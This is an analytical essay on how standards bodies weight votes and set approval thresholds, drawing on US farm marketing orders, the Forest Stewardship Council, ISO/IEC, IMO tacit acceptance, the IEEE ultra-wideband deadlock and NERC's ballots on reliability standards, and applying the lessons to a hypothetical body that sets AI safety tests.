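It is hard to measure how good each voter is. A voter who is right 99% of the time should have a weight of 4.6, twice that of one who is right 90% of the time, but it takes a long record to tell them apart. A blockchain stores thousands of past votes, which can provide that record. Haghtalab and colleagues study groups that learn from experience, such as engineers who repeatedly choose which prototype to build. They look for weights that make the group's average result over many decisions nearly as good as if it had always followed the voter who turned out to be best. Such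 weights exist for any voting rule, but the general method chooses them partly at random. If the weights must depend only on the voters' records, no reasonable rule that always gives a definite winner can guarantee this result.

Standards bodies also face the less informative of the study's two situations, in which voters see only the results of the option they chose. If members reject a test, they rarely find out what it would have caught. The guarantee in that situation is weaker by a factor of the square root of the number of voters, about 4.5 for 20 members. Competence weights could still work for narrow questions whose answers later become known, such as whether other laboratories can reproduce a test result. They don't help members decide how much to give up for safety. A developer with excellent engineers may also have both the best judgement and the strongest reason to vote against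 that judgement.

### Counting heads or counting volume

American farmers vote on rules for their own industries under statutes that combine the number of voters with their output in several ways. A federal marketing order can set minimum quality or size requirements for a crop in a region, and it binds those who voted against it. The Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 generally requires approval by two-thirds of the growers or by growers of two-thirds of the volume. For cherries, apples and cranberries that go to canners or freezers, processors who handled more than half the volume must also approve, according to the text published by the US Department of Agriculture.

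Other farm programmes, which mostly raise money for research and promotion, use different tests. The egg statute, in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), requires two-thirds of the producers voting, or a simple majority if that majority produced at least two-thirds of the eggs. The honey rule, in OpenJurist's *7 USC 4611*, is stricter and requires a majority of voters who also account for at least half the quantity. A general statute on farm commodities, also on Justia, lets each programme choose a majority of voters, a majority of volume, or both.

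For example, suppose ten large growers produce 70% of a crop and 90 small growers produce the rest. All the large growers and 20 of the small ones support the first proposal, so it has 30% of the voters but 77% of the volume. All the small growers support the second proposal and all the large ones oppose it, so it has 90% of the voters but 30% of the volume.

| Rule | Large growers' proposal | Small growers' proposal |
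|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of growers, or of volume (1937 act) | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of volume (an option for farm commodities) | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds of producers, or a majority with two-thirds of output (eggs) | Fails | Passes |
| Majority of voters who also have half the quantity (honey) | Fails | Fails |

The word "or" in the 1937 act makes change easy, since either large or small growers can pass a proposal that the other group opposes. The two groups could even reverse each other's decisions. The "and" in the honey rule prevents this but lets either group block the other. An AI standards body that counted both companies and, for example, the number of people using their models would face the same choice. "And" is safer if the main worry is developers loosening a test, but it also makes tests harder to tighten.

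### Three chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

Class voting divides members by interest rather than size. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an international organisation that sets standards for responsible forestry, has an unusually thorough version. Companies that meet its standards can put its label on their timber and paper.

FSC's *Statuts* (2026) divide the members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the global North and South have half the votes each. In each half, individual members together hold 10% of the votes and organisations hold the rest. The organisations in the southern social group, for example, together have 15% of all votes. If there were 20 of them, each would have 0.75%, and if there were 100, each would have 0.15%. New members therefore dilute the votes of others in their group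 but do not increase the group's share.

A motion needs a simple majority in each of the three chambers and two-thirds of the votes overall. The chambers have equal weight, so the overall figure is the average of the percentages voting yes in each chamber. A motion with 60% support in every chamber therefore fails, and one with 51% in two chambers needs 98% in the third. Members with more than half the voting power in each chamber must take part, and abstentions count towards that quorum but not towards the result.

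The chamber majorities make it much easier to block a motion if the opposition is concentrated in one chamber. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, opponents need just over a third of the votes. At FSC, they need only half the votes in one chamber, or a sixth of the total. The northern members of the economic chamber could therefore block any motion on their own if they all voted against it. The campaign group Earthsight complains in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* that the wood industry organises to veto the most vital rule changes. But the northern members of either the environmental or the social chamber can block motions the industry supports in the same way.

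Members can still agree on difficult subjects under the double test. They had been divided for more than a decade over how to treat large forests without roads or settlements when they approved a new approach by an overwhelming majority, according to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*. At the October 2025 assembly, members voted on 36 motions and passed at least 16 (FSC, 2025). FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) also lists a proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber and one to change the percentages for individuals and organisations. The statutes as amended that month still have three chambers and the 10% limit, so neither proposal changed the rules. A fourth chamber would have cut each existing chamber's share from a third to a quarter, if all four had equal weight, and approving it would have required an average of two-thirds of the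 votes across the existing chambers.

The chambers are not balanced at every stage. Before the 2025 assembly, a survey of members decided the order of the policy motions, and every member counted equally (FSC, 2025). Any motion that the assembly did not reach would lapse, so a chamber with many members could have more influence over the agenda than over the votes. Late changes to a motion's wording, however, required signatures from ten members of each chamber.

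A body can also use classes without giving each one a veto. The North American power industry, for example, combines the results from its segments into a single figure.

### One amendment under four rules

Suppose the six developers from the first example vote on the proposed ten-attempt hacking test in a body that also includes three business customers and two public-interest groups. Under size weighting, the developers keep their combined 100 votes, each customer has three and each public-interest group has one, for a total of 111. Every rule compared here requires at least two-thirds approval.

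A and B can easily afford the longer test and support it, as do the customers and the public-interest groups. The four smaller developers oppose it because of the cost. A year later, after the test has delayed several releases, all six developers want to go back to one attempt, and everyone else objects.

| Rule | Move to ten attempts | Return to one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | 7 of 11 (64%): fails | 6 of 11 (55%): fails |
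| Votes by size | 76 of 111 (68%): passes | 100 of 111 (90%): passes |
| Average of the three classes | 78%: passes | 33%: fails |
| Average, plus a majority in each class | 33% of developers: fails | No customers or groups: fails |

Size weighting lets the two largest developers introduce the test with some help from others, but it also lets the developers abolish it without anyone else's consent. The class veto prevents that, but it lets four small developers block the test from being introduced. Averaging the classes produces the better safety result in both cases here, partly because the customers and public-interest groups in this example agree with each other. If they wanted a useless test, averaging would let them impose it with the support of only two of the six developers.

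The body could also combine these rules by keeping the class veto but weighting developers' votes by revenue within their class. The longer test would then have 65% of the developers' weighted vote and would pass. It is therefore hard to predict who will win under "balanced" class voting without knowing how the body counts votes inside each class.

### Shifting power without changing a rule

Companies can change the balance of votes without amending the voting rules. Under one vote per member, the ten-attempt test fell just short, with 7 of 11 votes. If A registers a subsidiary as a separate member, the count becomes 8 of 12 and the test is adopted. Overcoming a class veto this way is harder, because A would need three subsidiaries in the developers' class to turn two votes out of six into five out of nine.

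Blockchain designers take this problem seriously because anyone can create new identities online at almost no cost. *On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols* (Müller, Penzkofer and colleagues, 2020) calls a voting system fair if participants cannot change their total power by splitting into several voters or merging into one. This holds when power is exactly proportional to weight. The paper achieves this by having each computer repeatedly consult a random sample of the others, choosing those with more weight more often. A standards body that holds a single ballot with a fixed threshold has no such guarantee. It can stop the crudest form of splitting by treating all companies under common control as one member, provided it knows who owns whom. FSC requires organisations applying to its economic chamber to name their parent company.

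Mergers can also change the power of companies that take no part in them. If B buys C, the merged company has 40 votes, the same as A. With a threshold of 67, a proposal then passes if and only if A and the merged company both support it. D, E and F lose all their power, although their votes and the rules haven't changed. With a threshold of 51, the same merger helps them. D's chance of being decisive doubles from 19% to 38%, because A and the merged company can each win with the support of D and one of the smallest companies. If A buys C instead, it has 55 votes and wins every simple-majority vote alone.

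A company can also gain control by growing. If A's revenue doubles while the others' stays the same, and the body recalculates the weights, A has 57% of the votes. The farm statutes measure output over a "representative period", which makes it harder for a producer to gain votes by briefly raising output before a ballot. A standards body could average revenue over several years and cap any one company's share of the votes. However, a cap gives a large company a reason to split into several members, unless the body counts affiliates as one.

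New members usually dilute the power of old ones, but they can also increase it. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, its six countries had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes in their joint council, and decisions under weighted voting needed 12. Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never total exactly 11. After three more countries joined in 1973, Luxembourg had 2 votes out of 58, and decisions needed 41. Its share of the votes had fallen from 6% to 3%, but its vote could now be decisive, because the four largest countries had 40 votes together and needed one more country to reach 41.

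When a body sorts members into classes, a company may gain more by joining the right class than by adding votes. Many businesses build small AI models and also sell products based on other companies' models, so they could register as developers or as customers. FSC now asks applicants for evidence of interest and experience in the field of the chamber they want to join, and it requires members to report changes that might affect which chamber they belong in.

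Members can also pool votes that formally remain separate. At FSC, one member may cast proxy votes for up to five organisations and any number of individuals, though the 10% limit on individuals keeps those individual proxies from counting for much. The 1937 farm act goes further and lets a cooperative vote on behalf of all its members. Suppose 60 of a region's 100 growers belong to a cooperative, and a proposal has the support of 35 of them and 10 of the other 40 growers. The proposal gets 45% if everyone votes separately, but it gets 70% and passes if the cooperative casts all 60 of its members' votes in favour.

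## How large a majority should a change need?

Once a standards body has settled who votes and with what weight, it must decide how many votes an amendment needs. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic analysis in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a member would choose before knowing which proposals will come up.

### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

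A member faces two kinds of cost. The first is the expected harm from changes that other members push through, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book available on Econlib, they explain that these costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity because a member with a veto can refuse anything harmful. The second is the time, staff and concessions needed to reach agreement, which increase with the threshold. If these were the only costs, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule, as they point out in the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*. The best threshold is the one where the two kinds of cost add up to the lowest total.

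*The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter, gives the example of an oil field with many owners. An owner with more modern equipment than most might welcome an overall limit on drilling, since each owner's wells affect the others. But if a simple majority sets the individual quotas, the other owners could give that owner a small share.

Suppose a company on a nine-member standards body is comparing three voting rules for amendments. If five votes can pass an amendment, the company expects amendments it opposes to cost it $2.4 million a year and negotiation to cost $0.5 million, for a total of $2.9 million. If seven votes are needed, it expects those costs to be $0.8 million and $1.3 million, for a total of $2.1 million. If all nine are needed, it expects no cost from amendments it opposes, but negotiation costs $6 million because any member can hold out for a favour. The company should therefore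 prefer the seven-vote rule.

If the nine members got on well and could reach unanimity for $1.5 million, unanimity would be best. At $2.1 million, requiring seven votes or nine would be equally good. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) makes the same point about the theory in general, that the lowest total cost may lie at an extreme and more than one majority may be best. So the theory can't justify a two-thirds rule without estimates of both costs. It also counts only the costs to members, so even unanimity does not protect bystanders.

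### The case for a simple majority

Douglas Rae, a political scientist, asked which threshold would least often disappoint a member by passing an amendment they oppose or rejecting one they support. Taylor (1969) confirmed in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that the answer is a simple majority. If six of nine members support an amendment, passing it disappoints three and rejecting it disappoints six. A simple majority always disappoints the smaller side, so it minimizes the chance of disappointment for someone equally likely to be any of the nine members.

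The table shows what happens when each of nine members decides independently and has a 70% chance of supporting an amendment. For example, the chance that all nine support it is 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

| Votes needed | Amendment passes | A given member opposes it, but it passes | A given member supports it, but it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 24% | 4% |
| 6 | 73% | 17% | 14% |
| 7 | 46% | 8% | 31% |
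| 8 | 20% | 2% | 52% |
| 9 | 4% | 0% | 66% |

The total chance of disappointment is lowest with five votes, at 28%, only slightly higher with six, and climbs steeply after that. Moving from six votes to seven blocks more than a quarter of all amendments, even though members like them just as much. Real bodies probably do better, because members talk before the ballot and drafters change the text to win votes. If all nine members followed the same expert, the amendment would pass 70% of the time under any threshold.

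Rae's result also assumes that an unwanted amendment passing is as bad for a member as a wanted one failing. If it is twice as bad, an amendment should pass only when its supporters outnumber its opponents by at least two to one, which is a two-thirds rule. A 75% rule implies that it is three times as bad. That may be reasonable for a plug or a file format, where a bad change makes existing products useless. For a safety standard, the ratio depends on whether the change tightens or loosens the requirements.

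### Tightening and loosening

A high threshold lets an existing rule stay in place with less support than a new rule would need to replace it. Suppose an amendment needs seven of nine votes, and six members want a hacking test to allow ten attempts while three want it to allow one. Neither group has enough votes to change the protocol, so the limit stays at whichever number was adopted first, even though the members' opinions are the same in both cases.

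A high threshold is fairly safe when developers want to drop an expensive test. They have to persuade more of the other members, and if those members wrongly refuse, the usual result is some unnecessary testing. But when a body needs a new test for a new danger, the same threshold lets a few of the companies that would pay for the test keep the weaker protocol. Power companies have voted down reliability rules for the North American grid in much the same way. A wrong refusal may then harm people who have no vote. A standard can also become weaker while its wording stays the same. A one-attempt test might be adequate for a model that is slow and expensive to run, but not for one that a criminal can run a thousand times for a few dollars.

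One response is to set different thresholds, for example five votes out of nine to tighten a standard and seven to loosen it. If each member has a 70% chance of agreeing, a tightening amendment passes 90% of the time and a loosening one 46%. The rule in force still has some advantage, because whichever version is already in place survives when three or four members favour the stricter one. With a threshold of seven in both directions, the existing version survives when three to six members favour the stricter one.

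The ratio argument could justify going further. If missing a dangerous model is twice as bad as running an unnecessary test, a third of the members should be enough to tighten the protocol and two-thirds should be required to loosen it, but few companies would join a body with those rules.

If loosening a standard takes a larger majority than tightening it, somebody also has to decide which amendments loosen it. A new set of hacking tasks may be harder for one model and easier for another, and a proposer can bundle a small tightening with a large loosening. A workable test is to require the larger majority whenever a product that fails under the current text could pass under the new one. Members will still disagree about whether some amendments meet that test, so the body needs a neutral reviewer to decide.

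Requirements added by mistake also become hard to remove. Suppose a test passes by five votes to four and turns out to be useless. Even if two of its supporters change their minds, the six votes for repeal are not enough. Members who foresee this may vote against a test they would have been willing to try. It would help if the test expired after two years unless five members voted to renew it.

Requiring a larger majority to weaken a standard than to strengthen it makes most sense where the voters pay for the tests and outsiders bear most of the risk. The case is weaker where customers who pay nothing for testing hold many of the votes, or where large developers could use expensive tests to burden small rivals.

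### Abstentions at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC approve a change only if two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Both tests apply whether the change tightens or loosens a standard. The current edition of these rules took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

Under the limit of a quarter, it takes three yes votes to offset each no vote. Suppose only the 30 participating members vote, with 12 in favour, 4 against and 14 abstaining. Abstentions don't count, so exactly a quarter of the votes are against the draft, and it passes with the support of 40% of the members. The approval clauses set no quorum to prevent this. If one of the abstainers votes no instead, the share against rises to 29% and the draft fails unless three more members vote yes. A member with serious doubts therefore gives up a good deal of influence by abstaining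 out of politeness.

Votes against a draft also don't count unless they come with technical comments, so a dispute about what is "technical" can decide a ballot. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee official has two weeks to contact a national body whose comments are not clearly technical. If they can't agree, the matter goes to the technical management board. In the example, the draft fails with 12 votes for and 5 against, but it would pass if one of the five votes against weren't counted. A country that mainly objects to the cost of a test therefore has good reason to find a flaw in the test's design, so that its vote counts.

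If a draft fails, as Microsoft's document format did at its first ballot in 2007, the committee may revise it and hold another eight-week ballot, return it for comments, put it forward as a technical specification (a less formal type of document), or cancel the project.

### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a way to stop inattentive members from holding up a change. Its early conventions usually required two-thirds of the member states to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO explains that this normally meant an amendment needed more acceptances than the convention itself had needed, which led to long delays. None of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) ever received enough acceptances.

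Governments eventually had to write a new convention. According to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*, the 1974 version included the amendments agreed up to then and introduced tacit acceptance. A committee first adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the governments present and voting. Under the treaty text on i-law, governments then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment is accepted unless more than a third of them object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Amendments to the convention's articles and general provisions still need explicit acceptance.

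Suppose 150 governments belong to the convention. Sixty support an amendment, 20 oppose it and 70 never reply. Under the old rule, the amendment fails because it needs 100 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, it takes effect unless the 20 opponents have very large fleets, because stopping it would otherwise require 51 objections. Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force* reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

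Tacit acceptance overcomes inertia but not determined opposition, and the tonnage rule lets a handful of states with large shipping registers block a change. Tacit acceptance also makes consent less meaningful, because a government that lacks the staff to study an amendment accepts it by default. An AI standards body could use tacit acceptance only for amendments that tighten a standard. If silence also counted in favour of loosening, developers could weaken a test while smaller members weren't paying attention.

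### How long agreement takes

Some of the best measurements of delay come from the IETF, the internet standards body that works by rough consensus. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, investigated whether the IETF slowed down as the internet became commercial and companies had more to fight over. The IETF publishes some documents as standards and others only as information or experiments, after the same review process. Companies have little reason to fight over documents that nobody has to follow, so the informational and experimental ones show roughly how long the process takes without commercial conflict.

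The 2010 manuscript of Simcoe's article analyses 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Standards took 774 days on average, while the other published documents took 595. Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of email addresses on a working group's mailing list that came from commercial domains. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time standards took, relative to the other documents. The private sector's share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard.

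The size of the effect depends on the method. It falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares only drafts from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts off the standards track. All the estimates link conflicting interests to longer delays, but the study does not compare voting thresholds, so it doesn't show how much time a lower one would have saved. Some of the delay may also have produced better standards.

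*Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) models the choice between speed and quality. Two companies each have a proposal whose quality only they know, and each waits for the other to give in. They can't compromise or pay each other. Both gain more from a better standard, but the company whose proposal wins gains more than the other. A company with a good proposal holds out longer, so the better proposal wins. However, the greater the winner's advantage, the longer both hold out and the more value they lose through delay.

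The formulas in the 2009 manuscript of the model make it possible to put numbers on this. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the companies obtain the following shares of what they would gain by adopting the better proposal at once:

| Method | Winner gains twice as much as loser | Winner gains three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until one company gives in | 80% | 69% |
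| Toss a coin immediately | 75% | 75% |
| Wait for a time, then let a neutral party choose at random | 86% | 82% |

The neutral party does well despite knowing nothing about the proposals, because sponsors have usually withdrawn the worst ones by the time it steps in. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a neutral member with the deciding vote could play this role in a body that doesn't require unanimity. A government agency could also play it by promising to choose if the industry hasn't agreed by a certain date.

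A deadline that cancels the project instead favors members who want to keep the existing text. ISO's new rules allow 36 months for a project to reach approval, plus a single extension of up to 12 months for standards and amendments. After that, the project lapses and any existing text stays in force, so these members only have to hold out until the deadline. In the model, both companies would rather have either proposal than none. But in a dispute over a stricter safety test, the opponents often prefer the current protocol and gain from every month of delay, so the problem is probably worse than in the model.

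### The ultra-wideband deadlock

A 75% threshold proved too high in one case at IEEE, the engineering association that sets the standards for Wi-Fi. One of its task groups had to choose a design for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology that promised speeds up to 500 times those of Bluetooth. Intel led the supporters of one design and Motorola led the supporters of the other, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ultrawide Gap on Ultrawideband*.

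*Albuquerque Meeting Minutes* (Miller, 2003) records that Intel's design won the first vote that November by 89 to 65. In the ballot to confirm it, 96 members voted yes, 69 voted no and 3 abstained. The design received 58% of the 165 counted votes but needed 124 votes to be confirmed, so 42 opponents would have been enough to block it. Many of the 69 who voted no doubted that the design complied with US radio rules, and several offered to reconsider if the regulator confirmed in writing that it did. Some of their explanations were almost identical.

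By January 2005, the group was preparing a confirmation vote on the rival design. It had switched to anonymous ballots, and its chair said the main reason was block voting (Wineinger, *Monterey Meeting Minutes*, 2005). Neither design ever reached 75%. *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (RCR Wireless News, 2006) reported that both camps would take their products to market without a common standard. The vote to disband the group had 94.7% support (Microwave Journal, *UWB Standardization Collapses*).

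Heile (2006), the chair, wrote in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* that one side had been willing to make a joint proposal, while the other had refused and had enough votes to block progress. He also told colleagues that the 75% requirement made blocking relatively easy. Sherman (2006) replied in *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal* with several possible remedies, including a 66% threshold and giving votes to organisations instead of individuals. The design in the 2003 ballot would still have failed at 66%. It would have passed under a simple majority rule, although many of its opponents thought it might break the law.

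Another task group in the same part of IEEE avoided a deadlock by putting two optional radio designs into one draft. IEEE records that the draft passed by 158 votes to 19, with 19 abstentions. That kind of compromise is less useful for a safety test, because if a protocol let developers choose between one attempt and ten, a model that could pass only the one-attempt version would still pass.

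## What happened when power companies voted on their own reliability rules?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit body, sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which serves nearly 400 million people in the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. The power industry votes on these standards. A standard that wins the vote goes to NERC's board and then to government regulators, which in the United States means the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A standard becomes enforceable once FERC approves it, as the commission explains in an order on data centres (FERC, 2026).

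NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process, describes the steps. Anyone may propose a standard. If a committee accepts the proposal, a drafting team writes the text and opens it to comment for at least 45 days. Members of NERC's voter roll have the first 30 days to sign up for that ballot, and they vote in the last ten days. If the draft fails, the team usually revises it and tries again, which can take several rounds. Once the team has stopped changing the text, it holds a final ballot, where earlier votes stand unless members change them. The team can skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85% approval.

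### How NERC counts the votes

NERC sorts its voters into ten segments. Five consist mainly of companies that own power lines, generate electricity or sell it. The others are regional grid operators, large electricity users, small electricity users, government bodies, and the regional organisations that oversee reliability. A ballot is valid if at least 75% of those who signed up for it vote or abstain. A standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass.

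In a segment with ten or more voters, the share in favour is the segment's score, between 0 and 1. In a smaller segment, each vote is worth a tenth of a full segment, so four voters have a combined weight of 0.4. Abstentions and negative votes without comments don't affect the score.

Suppose three segments vote 55–45, 18–2 and 4–0. By head count, 77 of the 124 voters are in favour, or 62%. The segments' weights are 1, 1 and 0.4, so their scores are 0.55, 0.9 and 0.4, which add up to 1.85. Dividing 1.85 by the total weight of 2.4 gives 77%, and the standard passes. Dividing it by the number of segments gives 62%, and the standard fails.

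The 2025 white paper describes the second method, but in practice NERC divides by the total weight, as its *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) and ballot sheets show. Under the white paper's wording, added support could also defeat a standard. With only the first two segments voting, the example standard would pass with 72.5%, but it would fail if the third segment then added four supporters and no opponents.

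One of those sheets, NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary*, covers a revision of the standard on physical security:

| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 43 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Regional grid operators | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Companies that supply customers | 36 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Utilities that depend on others' lines | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
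| Generators | 29 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Brokers and marketers | 22 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small electricity users | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Government bodies | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Regional reliability organisations | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Total | 147 | 108 | 6.4 | 3.89 |

NERC recorded a weighted vote of 60.75% (3.89 divided by 6.4), so the revision fell short. Dividing by the nine segments that voted would have given 43%. The same document lists the result for a standard on keeping trees away from power lines, which passed by 227 votes to 30. NERC recorded 90.87% approval, but under the white paper's wording the figure would have been 64% and the standard would have failed.

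The reduced weights keep a nearly empty segment from having too much power. With a full segment's weight, the one government voter in the table would have counted for as much as all 74 transmission owners. Even at a tenth of a segment's weight, a vote in a small segment counts for much more than a transmission owner's vote. If only transmission owners had changed sides, 29 of the 31 who voted no would have had to do so for the revision to pass. It would also have passed if seven other opponents had changed sides, namely the three in the small segments and four of the marketers.

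A draft of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2018) says the system is meant to prevent any two interests from dominating and any single interest from defeating a standard. Low turnout in the small segments makes this harder to guarantee. In the physical security ballot, any two full segments held 31% of the weight, slightly less than needed to block the revision. If the small segments had had a combined weight of less than 1.0 instead of 1.4, two full segments voting unanimously against the revision could have defeated it on their own.

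### Who turns up to vote

The five full segments had 78% of the weight in that ballot, so they could have passed the revision without anyone else's support. Electricity users have two of the ten segments, but class voting protects only those who vote. They cast a single vote, which carried 1.6% of the weight.

NERC reports that both user segments are chronically short of members and that four of the ten segments have never reached their full weight. The voter roll shrank by 15% between 2017 and 2024. Only a small proportion of eligible companies belong to it, so many companies that have to obey the standards take no part in approving them.

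Workload is part of the explanation. Some companies told NERC that they could no longer keep up with the drafts and ballots. The sign-up rule makes this worse, because a company that misses the first ballot usually can't vote on that project, even if the drafters later change the text in a way that affects it. NERC also found that some members vote no because they haven't read the draft. The requirement to add comments is a weak safeguard against this, since a member can endorse someone else's. On the physical security sheet, many votes against came with "third-party comments".

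Large utilities, by contrast, have too many votes. A utility that owns lines, runs power plants, supplies customers and trades electricity can join a segment for each business. NERC (2026) reminded members that a company and its affiliates may have only one vote per segment, and that they must give up duplicate votes after a merger. This rule prevents a company from registering ten subsidiaries as generators, but the company can still vote as a generator, a transmission owner and a marketer.

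A survey for the 2025 white paper drew 170 responses, and some respondents complained that large utilities can dominate ballots this way. The physical security ballot partly supports the complaint. According to the names on the sheet, 34 organisations voted in four or five segments each. They cast 140 of the 255 counted votes and had 46% of the weight, more than enough to block the revision if they had all voted against it. But 18 of them voted for it in every segment, and 14 voted against it in every segment. The other two, Black Hills and FirstEnergy, split their votes.

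No single utility came close to controlling the result. Duke Energy's four votes against carried about 1.1% of the weight, while a company that voted only as a transmission owner had 0.2% and a single regional grid operator had 1.6%. The more serious problem is that the segments, which are supposed to represent separate interests, largely repeated each other. The same companies filled much of each one, and all five full segments were between 52% and 61% in favour.

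Some survey respondents defended the present system because a company has different duties in each role. A rule on generator testing matters to its power plants but may hardly affect its trading desk. This argument is reasonable when a rule treats the businesses differently, and a ballot on physical security may not test it fairly. Still, 32 of the 34 organisations voted the same way each time, so letting them vote four or five times mostly gave each organisation's opinion more weight.

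### The ballots that failed

Many of NERC's recent difficulties concern solar farms, wind farms and batteries. These connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters and respond to disturbances differently from the large spinning generators the older rules were written for. For example, the rule on reporting disturbances had size thresholds that suited conventional power stations. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025) describes widespread losses of solar power at many plants that didn't meet those thresholds. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write new or revised standards for inverter-based equipment.

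Grid planners need accurate computer models of such equipment to predict how it will behave. Several attempts to require better models and planning failed, as did the first attempt to define "inverter-based resource". Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, tracked the ballots on generator models, and its project updates also give the votes on the definitions. The results for late 2025 come from NYSRC.

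| Subject | Ballot | Weighted approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of generators | January 2023 | 26% | Failed |
| Models of generators | July 2023 | 44% | Failed |
| Definition of "inverter-based resource" | January 2024 | 44% | Failed |
| Definition of "inverter-based resource" | April 2024 | 67.55% | Passed |
| Definition of a single inverter-based unit | January 2024 | 45% | Failed |
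| Definition of a single inverter-based unit | April 2024 | 61% | Failed |
| Detailed models for planning studies | November 2025 | 32% | Failed |
| Energy-assurance planning | December 2025 | 18% | Failed |

The two-thirds threshold accounts for only one of the seven failures. The definition of a single unit, voted on in April 2024, received more than half the weighted vote and would have passed under a simple majority rule, but the other six would still have failed.

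The industry may still accept a rule that does poorly on its first ballot. That ballot takes place during the first comment period, before the drafters can answer objections, so a company that wants changes has good reason to vote no and say why. Approval of the main definition rose by 24 percentage points in three months, and the definition passed by less than one point. Several survey respondents considered repeated rounds essential to getting the text right.

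Failed ballots can delay a standard for years. FERC approved the standard on generator models in February 2026, according to Texas RE, more than three years after the first failed ballot in the table. Some of that time may have improved the standard, but the grid kept changing while the drafters worked. These failures show that companies sometimes reject changes aimed at risks the regulator considers urgent, but they don't establish how often ballots on NERC's standards fail overall. NERC can also get large majorities, as it did in the ballot on trees.

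### When the board stepped in

NERC's board has a special power to complete a standard when the usual process fails to produce one that a regulator has ordered. The board had never used this power in more than a decade, but NERC reports that it did so twice in 2024. The first case concerned the ability of inverter-based plants to "ride through" disturbances, or stay connected during a brief fault instead of shutting down. The second concerned generators' ability to run in cold weather. In both cases, FERC had told NERC to act, and the ballots had not produced a standard with enough support.

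These two cases are the best evidence against letting the industry have the last word. If a power station trips offline in a storm, its owner loses some revenue, but homes and businesses that had no effective voice in the ballot may lose their electricity. The board could act because FERC's orders had already required a standard, leaving the industry to vote on its contents.

The later history of the ride-through standard suggests that an override may also change how companies vote on revisions. FERC approved the standard in July 2025. NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records that a revised version passed in July 2026 with 88%, although the New York council itself voted against it. By then, defeating the revision would have left the industry with the version FERC had already approved, rather than with no ride-through rule. Companies that had preferred no new rule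 to the original draft could therefore have a reason to support an improved one.

The threat of an override does not make every ballot succeed. The two failures in late 2025 came after the board had shown it would use its power. But the threat gives companies more reason to negotiate over a draft when the board would otherwise complete the text itself. It is useful only when someone outside the industry has identified the danger. A change in late 2023 partly fixed this by letting NERC's board direct work on a needed standard without waiting for FERC.

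### Voting on the voting rules

In February 2025 the board set up a task force to speed up the whole process. Ten of its members came from utilities, power generators and a regional grid operator, and two were NERC trustees. FERC sent a thirteenth member who could not vote. None of the thirteen worked for an organisation representing electricity customers.

The task force's white paper offered three main ways to change the ballots. The most ambitious would abolish them and use a process similar to government rulemaking, in which NERC would publish a draft, invite comments from anyone, and send the revised text to its board. The second would replace the large voter roll with a standing body of 22 people, two from each of 11 sectors. A company and its affiliates would have to choose one sector. The third would keep the present system but adjust the voting segments, for example by merging large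 and small electricity users.

A standing body would guarantee electricity users two voters in every ballot, or 9% of the seats, compared with 1.6% of the weight in the physical security ballot. It would also make representatives explain their votes in writing. But if all 22 representatives voted with equal weight, eight could block a standard. The white paper did not settle the weights or how representatives should vote when their own sector disagreed. For standards that a regulator had ordered, the option would reduce the ballot to a single advisory vote before the board decided.

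There were good reasons to be wary of removing ballots. Many survey respondents wanted to keep them, along with the two-thirds threshold, as protection against poorly supported standards. The task force itself warned that without a vote it would be harder to tell how much support a standard had, which could lead to more challenges later. NERC says companies challenge few standards after it submits them to regulators, though it gives no figures and is describing its own process. If that is right, its ballots may do more to settle disputes than negotiation did for the environmental rules that Coglianese studied.

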